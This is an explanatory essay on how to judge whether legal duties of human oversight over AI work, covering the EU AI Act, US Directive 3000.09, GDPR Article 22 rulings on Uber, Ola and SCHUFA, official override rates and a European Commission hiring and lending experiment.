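# How to tell whether a legal requirement for human oversight of AI works

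## What the rules require and what success would mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a person, the overseer, to monitor an AI system in use and correct or stop it when needed. An overseer might be a caseworker who reviews a computer's recommendation to refuse a benefit, or an officer who must approve a target that software has proposed. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and US military policy has a comparable rule for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Both assume that an overseer will notice when the system is wrong and correct the problem before anyone is harmed. Whether overseers do so is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the rules require and what counts as success.

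### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. They include remote biometric identification, school admissions and exam marking, recruitment, welfare eligibility, credit scoring, police risk assessment, asylum applications and legal research for judges, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. The European Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

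The oversight rule itself is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Paragraph 2 gives the aim: to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under misuse that one could reasonably foresee, and in particular the risks that remain after the Act's other safeguards have done their work. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 then names five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

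- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

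All five are abilities, so an overseer could have every one of them and still approve one wrong output after another. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

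The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers can otherwise organise their own resources as they choose, so the Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. They must also keep the system's automatic logs and report serious incidents. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller firms.

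Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this split between provider and deployer. Only the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where workload and routine help to produce it. They argue that the legal division of labour therefore does not match the causes of the bias. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points to a related enforcement problem. Article 14 requires that someone can in fact overturn the output, while a regulator mostly sees whether procedure was followed, such as whether the deployer appointed someone and whether the training took place. Bauer has a commercial interest in the subject as the head of a compliance consultancy, but the observation follows from the legal text.

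### When the duties begin

These rules do not apply yet. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the start of Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

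Operators of a system that is already on the market when the duties begin come under the Act only if they later change its design significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in the autumn of 2027 and run it for years outside Article 14. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

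The amendment did not change the staffing duty in Article 26(2), as the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. It did weaken a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they need only support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level for anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

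The Commission must report on the Act by 2 August 2028, including on whether its system of supervision needs strengthening. On that date, the Annex III duties will have applied for eight months and the Annex I duties will just be starting. For some years, therefore, most evidence about whether Article 14 works has to come from older laws, experiments and accident records.

### Directive 3000.09

The military rule is older. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. Its central requirement, according to a statement by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise, direct or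 operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have shown adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

The word "appropriate" does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise, or when. The requirement that the weapon system perform under realistic conditions is more concrete, and Article 14 has no equivalent. But it applies to the weapon system, and good results in trials are little evidence of whether the operator would notice a wrongly chosen target.

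On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, but publication of a new text is unconfirmed, so the 2023 wording is the latest confirmed version. Congress may also write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

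International talks have not produced a common standard. States discuss lethal autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts, and 42 states addressed a joint statement to the group in September 2025. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares British, NATO and American formulas, which describe the human role in different words.

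### Four links between a duty and less harm

The claim that an oversight requirement "works" is really a chain of four claims:

1. The law changes what organisations do.
2. Overseers then notice errors.
3. They correct those errors without spoiling good outputs.
4. Harm falls.

The chain from the legal requirement to its intended effect can break at any point. An employer whose recruiters already checked its software's rankings may respond to the law by only writing down what they already do. Another may appoint a reviewer but allow thirty seconds per file. An inspector would find a named, trained overseer at both employers.

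Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads overseers to accept wrong outputs without noticing the errors. The opposite, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An averse overseer may catch plenty of errors and still do harm by rejecting good outputs too. Article 14 names only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in the drafting history to explain the choice. They add that the duty to keep overseers aware of the bias will be hard to enforce, because proving that somebody relied too much on a machine requires knowing the right answer, and for many decisions nobody does. This also makes it hard to count the errors that overseers miss.

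Harm is the last link, and reducing it is the purpose of the law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from psychology, law and computer science, defines the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to the aim in paragraph 2. A correction does not reduce harm if it comes too late or if the error did not matter. Harm can also fall while overseers notice nothing, for example if the cost of compliance drives a poor product off the market. The law would then have worked, but not because of anything the overseers did.

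### Compared with what?

Studies of people and AI look at a person working alone, a person working with AI, and the AI working alone. What a study can show depends on which two of these arrangements it compares.

Suppose loan officers working alone decide 80 of 100 cases correctly, the software alone decides 92 correctly, and officers using the software decide 88 correctly. The software helps the officers, who get eight more cases right with it than without it. But a bank that must now put an officer over the software needs to know how the two together compare with the software alone. On the same data, adding the officers means four fewer correct decisions per 100 cases.

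Measuring what an overseer adds requires comparing the same system's results with and without the person's power to change its outputs. This is the AI-alone comparison. Showing that the person and AI together beat the person alone is not enough, because the AI may account for all of the improvement. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits; in error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them; in synergy, the two together do better than either would alone. Of the two comparisons that synergy involves, beating the AI alone is the one that justifies having an overseer. If the person alone would do better than the pair, it makes sense to stop using the system.

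How easily an analyst can observe the AI-alone outcome depends on the person's role. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles that people often confuse. The person may be a gate, so that no decision issues without a human contribution, or a switch, so that the system runs by default and the person can step in. They note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation as requiring a gate, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone with the capacity, information and authority to correct the system. With a switch, the logs can show what the system would have done without the intervention. With a gate, the analyst has to work out what would have happened if every recommendation had gone through unchanged and, if the system gives only a score, must also choose a cut-off.

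The comparison isolates the overseer's contribution but not the law's, since some organisations would have had an overseer anyway. Measuring the law's effect requires comparing organisations with and without the duty, or the same organisations before and after it applied. The first comparison also assumes that the system would be the same without an overseer, but a provider who knew that nobody would check the system's outputs might build it more carefully or not dare to sell it.

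### How an overseer can add errors

A small calculation shows why the AI-alone comparison matters. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong. Its overseers correct 40% of the wrong outputs (the detection rate) and wrongly reject 3% of the right ones (the false override rate). Assume that overriding a wrong output always makes it right and overriding a right output always makes it wrong.

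Of the 500 wrong outputs, the overseers correct 200 and leave 300. They also make 285 of the 9,500 right outputs wrong. That leaves 585 errors, 85 more than there would have been without oversight. Yet the overseers look active, because they have overridden 485 outputs, or 4.85% of the total, and can point to 200 real mistakes that they corrected.

In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. After review, the share of wrong outputs is

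*e*(1 − *d*) + *f*(1 − *e*).

The first term is the errors that the overseers missed and the second is the errors they made. Oversight reduces errors when this sum is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the system errs 5% of the time and 40% of those errors are detected, the highest tolerable false override rate is 0.40 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1%. At a 1% error rate, the limit drops to about 0.4%. The table gives the limit for several error rates.

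| Error rate of the system | Highest tolerable false override rate, 40% detection | Highest tolerable false override rate, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of all overrides must be right. In the example, only 41% are. The condition is hard to meet because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones. At a 5% error rate, an overseer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and at 1%, more than 99 times. Overseers therefore need to be more discerning as the system improves, but Bauer argues that their ability to override decays precisely when the system is good.

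The override rate is the easiest figure for an organisation to report, but it shows almost nothing about whether oversight reduces errors. If a system makes 500 errors, 485 overrides could all correct errors, leaving 15, or all replace correct decisions with wrong ones, leaving 985. A low override rate may likewise result from automation bias or from an excellent system.

Warnings about automation bias can also make results worse by this measure. Suppose training makes the overseers in the example more suspicious of every output, so that detection rises to 50% and false overrides to 4%. They now miss 250 errors and create 380, so the total rises to 630. Awareness of the bias helps only if it makes overseers better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

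The calculation counts all errors as equal, but Article 14 is concerned with risk, so the harm each error does also matters. In the example, the overseers prevent 200 errors and cause 285, so they still do good on balance if the errors they prevent are, on average, more than 1.43 times as harmful as the ones they cause. That could easily be true, because a wrongly approved asylum refusal may do far more harm than a wrongly delayed approval, and gross errors are probably easier to spot than subtle ones. However, overriding a wrong output does not always produce the right one. If it does so only three times in four, and otherwise replaces one wrong output with another, the tolerable false override rate in the example falls from 2.1% to about 1.6%.

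The two-person check on biometric matches makes sense only with such weights. Suppose two people each have the detection and false override rates of the example, judge independently, and can each block a match. A wrong match then gets through 36% of the time, compared with 60% for a single checker. But the pair also reject 5.9% of the right matches, so out of 10,000 matches they would stop 320 wrong ones and 561 right ones. This is a poor way to reduce errors overall, but it may be a good way to prevent wrongful arrests, provided that a wrongful arrest is at least 1.75 times as bad as a missed match. The gain also shrinks if the checkers don't judge independently, for instance because the second can see that the first has agreed.

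A study that scores overseers case by case will also miss errors they prevent in other ways. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the overseer who corrects single outputs from people who watch the system's behaviour over weeks and have it retrained or redesigned. A caseworker who reports that the software keeps misreading one kind of tax form may lower the system's error rate, and someone who presses the stop button during a breakdown may prevent thousands of errors at once.

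### Aims other than preventing errors

An asylum seeker whose claim is correctly refused may still have a complaint if no human being considered it. Many defenders of human oversight are concerned with complaints like this as well as with errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three grounds in the literature for linking oversight to fairness. The first is the correction of error and bias. The second is accountability, since a court can hold a person or a firm liable but not software. The third is empathy, meaning attention to circumstances that a fixed standard ignores; their example is a teacher who learns that a failing pupil has a learning disability or is caring for siblings at home. The paper also cites rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice tied the fairness of automated decisions to meaningful human intervention.

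It is debatable how much of this the AI Act adopts. Paragraph 2 refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Human dignity is a fundamental right in EU law, so the wording could cover it. But Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not name human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although much of the literature and the EU's earlier ethics guidelines did. They conclude that the Act only partly puts the wider aims into practice.

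Someone who values oversight for the sake of dignity can consistently support it even if it increases errors. In the example, it leads to 85 additional wrong decisions in every 10,000, affecting people who would have had a correct decision from the machine. Whether oversight serves dignity also depends on facts. If the point is that a person should consider each case, it matters how long overseers spent, whether they opened the file, and whether adding a relevant circumstance to a case changes what they decide. A reviewer who approves every recommendation unread fails this test as well as any test of accuracy.

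To assess accountability, we would need to know whether the named overseer had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. We would also need to know whether anyone answered for harm when it occurred, and whether victims obtained redress more often than in places with no overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Such arrangements provide someone to blame but fall short of accountability.

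Whether people can contest a decision is easier to study. They must first know that a machine was involved, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. Researchers can then measure how many people object, how long they wait and how often a human reviewer changes the result. It is also worth asking people whether they felt fairly treated, though a sham review may satisfy them as much as a real one.

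If people appeal wrong decisions more often than right ones, errors will be more common among the appeals a reviewer sees, perhaps 20% compared with 5% across all the system's decisions. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors could then wrongly override up to 10% of correct decisions, rather than 2.1%, before adding more errors than they fix. Reviewing appeals may therefore prevent more errors than having the same person check every output. But appeals only help people who learn of the decision, understand it and have the means to object, and in welfare, asylum and policing many do not.

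## What happened under earlier laws that required a human

The AI Act's oversight duties have not begun, but since May 2018 Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited what organisations may decide without a person. It is the closest thing to a test of the first link in the chain, whether a legal duty changes what organisations do.

### Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fully automated credit scoring is a typical example. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

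The rule covers only decisions made "solely" by software, so an organisation that puts a person between the software and the decision falls outside it and needs no exception. The easiest way to avoid the rule is therefore to appoint a reviewer who approves everything. EU guidelines try to prevent this by counting human involvement only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note). This test does not mention accuracy, so a reviewer who considered every case carefully would pass it even if they made more mistakes than the software.

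Many other laws have the same design. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that 20 prohibit or restrict solely automated decisions. An EU directive on law enforcement puts similar limits on the police. The idea is older than the GDPR, but *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that hardly anyone applied the provision that preceded Article 22.

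### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had decided to close the accounts, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The process looks respectable as Uber described it. Software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Under internal protocols, staff had to analyse facts beyond the software's signal before confirming or ruling out fraud.

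The court found that the decisions about three of the four drivers were nonetheless solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a person had really intervened in that case. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the court had no examples or figures of cases in which Uber's risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a first warning and before deciding. On these facts, the reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act", a phrase Fountain Court (2023) quotes from the ruling. Fountain Court is the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

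An interview persuaded the court, but job titles and written protocols did not. The time reviewers spent on each case played no reported part in its decision. Records of the staff's reasons might have helped Uber, because it had no account of how a reviewer had affected a particular decision. But contact with the driver is an imperfect sign of good oversight. A reviewer could spend an hour on trip records and find a mistake without calling anyone, or hold a polite interview and then confirm whatever the software had flagged. The dispute was about how Uber had made its decisions, so the court did not need to establish how often the software was wrong about fraud.

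The other two rulings dealt mainly with access to information. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola ruling, drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, and the court ordered Ola to explain enough for them to understand or challenge the decisions. As in the Uber case, human monitoring of a decision had to be meaningful and more than a token act. Across the three cases, the court treated ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings, fraud scores and account closures as automated decisions.

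The rulings also exposed an obstacle to collecting evidence, because the court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and that the people affected have just as much interest in an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation of such a decision in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a token reviewer may escape both the restriction on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain them. Drivers may then have to show that the reviewer was a token without the information that would help them do so.

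According to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record kept by the EU agency Eurofound, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling. The penalty was €584,000.

### SCHUFA and the score that settles the matter

Eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. SCHUFA does not itself refuse loans, so it could argue that it only prepared decisions and that the banks made them. The court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

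The decisive fact was that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also feared that if only the bank's final act counted as a decision, the agency and the bank could divide the work between them and leave the applicant without legal protection.

This is a stricter test than asking whether the reviewer had authority. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has both the formal and the real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, a bank could appoint a competent, trained loan officer with full authority, as Article 26 of the AI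 Act requires, and still breach the GDPR because the officer almost always follows the score.

SCHUFA in effect makes a low override rate legal evidence against the organisation. That makes sense for judging who determined the outcome, but the rate is a risky guide to whether oversight prevents errors. A bank could raise its override rate by having staff reverse some refusals at random, which would make its decisions look less automated but also make them worse.

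### The 2026 fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned decisions that no human reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts when low ratings persisted. Part of the fine was for failing to inform drivers properly. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

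The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, described the ground as a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). That is much easier to establish than the finding in Amsterdam, where people were involved and the court had to decide whether they had done anything. The regulator did not have to weigh a reviewer's authority, workload or reasons.

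Regulators have begun to describe what they expect in the harder cases. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drafted guidance in March 2025. The draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on literature, earlier guidelines, staff experience and the few court decisions available. The final version followed in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones outside the algorithm's inputs.

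The scope of Article 22 is still disputed. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation has brought a collective claim in the Netherlands arguing that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach the article. If the claim succeeds, the next question will be what a human reviewer could usefully do about decisions that a platform makes in seconds and in huge numbers.

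### Whether the law changed practice

The evidence from the Uber cases is mixed. Article 22 applied from May 2018, but the regulator found that Uber went on suspending drivers with no human involvement for up to four years, so the rule alone did not change its practice. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports the company's statement that software alone no longer closes accounts permanently. Investigation, litigation and publicity probably contributed to these changes, though the order of events does not prove it. It is not known what Uber's reviewers now do with a case, or how many wrongful closures they prevent.

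A handful of cases also cannot show how organisations in general responded. Courts and regulators mostly see disputes in which somebody complained, and the 2026 case needed a campaign group to gather the complaints. The case law does not include firms that introduced careful review in 2018, or firms with token reviewers whom nobody has challenged.

A before-and-after study would be far more informative, but no such study of Article 22 or a comparable law is known. One would be difficult to do for the GDPR because the rule took effect across the EU on a single day, so no member states went without it, and because it replaced an earlier provision on the same subject. Researchers would also need records from before 2018 showing which decisions a person had reviewed and which were wrong.

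Britain may offer a better opportunity, because it has loosened the rule. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the country's new data law lets organisations take most solely automated decisions by default, including most predictions about consumer credit and reoffending. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general prohibition still applies only to decisions that use special categories of personal data, such as health data.

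If a lender used the same scoring software in Britain and the EU, a researcher could compare its two branches before and after the British change. The researcher would look at how many applications a person reviews, how many refusals customers get overturned by complaining, and how many approved borrowers default. If the British branch dropped its reviewers and its results stayed level with those in the EU, the reviewers had probably been adding little. If the branch kept them, the old law may not have been the reason they were there. But default figures would not show how many applicants the lender wrongly refused. Removing a duty also may not have the opposite effect of imposing one, since a firm that has already built a review team may keep it out of habit.

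The EU also considered loosening Article 22, but member states dropped the proposal in an early compromise text, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi.

### How often officials depart from the software

For years, public authorities have used scoring systems that officials could overrule. The figures from these systems show what officials did with that power, but they are not evidence about Article 22, since nobody compared the same offices with and without a duty of human oversight. Three examples come up repeatedly in the debate.

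Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014, and the profile determined what help a job centre could offer. A computer assigned the profile from data about the person and answers to a questionnaire, and a counsellor could change it. Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland abolished the scheme in 2019, so this figure covers only its early period.

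Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, and the police use the result to decide on protection. Officers could raise the automatic risk level but not lower it. They left it unchanged in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms.

Catalonia's RisCanvi system scores prisoners on risks such as violent reoffending, and staff consider the scores in decisions about leave and parole. Staff disagreed with the score in 3.2% of cases, according to Spanish press reports.

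The three numbers come from secondary accounts, and the periods covered by the two Spanish ones are unconfirmed, so all three are best read as approximate. Critics still often cite them as proof that officials approve whatever the computer produces.

The numbers alone cannot prove that, because people also rarely override software that is nearly always right. Baum and Laux point out that a person who watches closely and leaves a correct output alone is still overseeing, because that person would have intervened if the output had been defective.

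If the system's error rate is known, however, the override rate sets an upper limit on the detection rate, because overseers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of outputs they changed. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, changing 0.58% of them could have corrected at most 5.8% of the errors. The table applies the same calculation to all three figures.

| Error rate of the system | Poland (0.58% changed) | RisCanvi (3.2% changed) | VioGén (5% changed) |
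|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at most 58% of errors corrected | up to 100% | up to 100% |
| 5% | at most 12% | at most 64% | up to 100% |
| 10% | at most 5.8% | at most 32% | at most 50% |
| 20% | at most 2.9% | at most 16% | at most 25% |

For VioGén, the error rate in the table has to be the share of cases that the system scored too low, because officers could not lower scores that were too high.

Whether the counsellors were rubber-stamping decisions therefore depends on how often the software was wrong. If the Polish system misclassified one person in ten, counsellors missed at least 94% of the mistakes. They could have caught nearly all the mistakes only if the software was wrong in well under 1% of cases, which would be remarkable for a short questionnaire about people's prospects of finding work.

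### What would tell a rubber stamp from a good system

True outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they are hard to use for judging risk scores. If VioGén rates a case as low risk and the victim is attacked, the score was not necessarily wrong, since low risk does not mean no risk. Comparing cases with the same score is more useful, because it can show whether the cases whose rating officers raised turn out to be more dangerous than those whose rating they left unchanged.

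Extra protection can hide whether officers were right to raise a score. Suppose that, without it, 12% of the raised cases and 4% of the others would end in new violence, and that the protection that follows a raised score cuts the risk by two-thirds. Both groups will then show a rate of 4%. The officers' judgment will look worthless in the data, even though they identified cases three times as dangerous as the rest and the protection prevented most of the attacks in those cases.

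Comparing officials who override the software at different rates is a way around this. A police station might assign cases by rota, so that every officer receives a similar mix, and some officers might raise the software's score in 10% of cases while others almost never do. If victims whose cases went to the first group suffer less violence overall, the overrides are doing some good. The second group's cases show roughly what would happen if the software's score always stood. The method fails if the officers differ in other ways, for instance if those who raise more scores also interview victims more thoroughly.

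Differences between officials are informative even without outcome data. If two counsellors receive similar cases and one changes 5% of the profiles while the other changes none, they must differ in the share of errors they catch, the share of correct profiles they change, or both. But individuals are hard to compare when changes are very rare. At the Polish rate, a counsellor with 200 cases a year would change about one profile, and nearly a third of counsellors would change none by chance. An office would need several years of records or have to compare whole job centres.

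An official who approves a ten-page file in eight seconds has not read it, however good the software is. A long review time proves less, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else. It would also help to know whether officials spend longer on unusual cases or on scores close to a cut-off, and whether they override the software less often towards the end of a shift or when the caseload rises. A drop in overrides at those times would suggest that officials are checking less carefully, since there is no obvious reason for the software to make fewer errors then.

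Recorded reasons are also useful, especially if officials must give them both when they agree with the system and when they disagree. Requiring a written justification only for overrides makes agreeing easier and may by itself lower the override rate. In Poland, the explanations offered for the low rate included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. All three are compatible with counsellors noticing errors and letting them stand, which would be a failure of the third link in the chain, correction, rather than the second.

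Finally, the log has to include changes to the inputs. Officials often enter the answers from which the software calculates its score. An official who thinks a score is wrong can change an answer to get a different score, and the system will record that the official agreed with the software.

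## The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

Workplace records rarely show how often software was wrong, or what officials would have decided without it. An experiment can measure both, because the researchers build the software and can withhold it from some participants. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran one on hiring and lending, both high-risk uses under the AI Act. It tested whether people who are free to override an AI system stop it from discriminating. The Commission linked the project to Article 14, then still a proposal. The results appeared in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, and in a longer report by the same team, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

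### Applicants, models and deciders

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023 and gave them two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could. They averaged 61 correct sums. The second, a trust game, stood in for a loan. Applicants learned that a loan of 100 points would grow to 300, and decided how much of the 300, if any, they would pay back. On average they returned 108 points.

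The researchers then used these results to train four random forests, which are models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Two predicted who would be among the best at sums, and two predicted who would repay the most. For each task, a "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

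The researchers first tried to correct the training data, but they could not protect both gender and nationality at once, so they left both out. Experts at a later workshop doubted that leaving out sensitive attributes guarantees fairness, since other attributes, such as income, can carry some of the same information. Leaving out gender and nationality also lowered the models' reported accuracy, from about 92% for the generic hiring and lending models to 85% for the fair ones.

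In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and had to pick one from each pair. They used a short table of gender, age group, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Those with AI also saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant.

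The researchers told deciders with the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead to discrimination. They told those with the fair AI that it was programmed to minimise the influence of both, so relying on it would avoid discrimination. Both groups knew they were free to follow or ignore the grades.

Deciders earned more if they chose well. In hiring, they received four points for every sum their applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points. In lending, they received whatever the borrower repaid. The researchers paid each decider for one of their choices, at €4.30 per 100 points. HR deciders earned €6.00 on average and bankers €4.40, on top of a participation fee.

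### Most grades made little difference

The deciders agreed with the AI barely more often than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers had predicted that deciders would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but found no difference.

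The deciders would have done better by following the grades every time, as the averages from Gaudeul and colleagues show.

| Task and AI | Result of deciders' choices | Result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
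| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |

People who made decisions without AI did no better than chance, and having AI did not improve their results. The right-hand column compares people's results with those of the AI alone, and people did worse in both tasks with both kinds of AI.

There are two reasons not to make too much of that loss. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the models then graded, so the models would probably do less well with new applicants. The money at stake was also small. Always following the generic AI would have earned an HR decider about 84 cents more, and always following the fair AI about 22 cents more. Some deciders may have thought it wasn't worth the effort to work out whether the grades were any good.

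### What happened to discrimination

Without AI, deciders favoured women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, the bias towards women disappeared. The generic AI moved choices towards men, but the two publications differ on how far. According to the 2024 paper by Gaudeul and colleagues, it turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the 2025 report show that it reduced the bias towards women overall and reversed it among male deciders.

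Without AI, German decision-makers were biased against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce this bias, and the generic AI pushed choices further against Italians. The fair models used neither gender nor nationality, so their design does not explain why only the gender bias fell.

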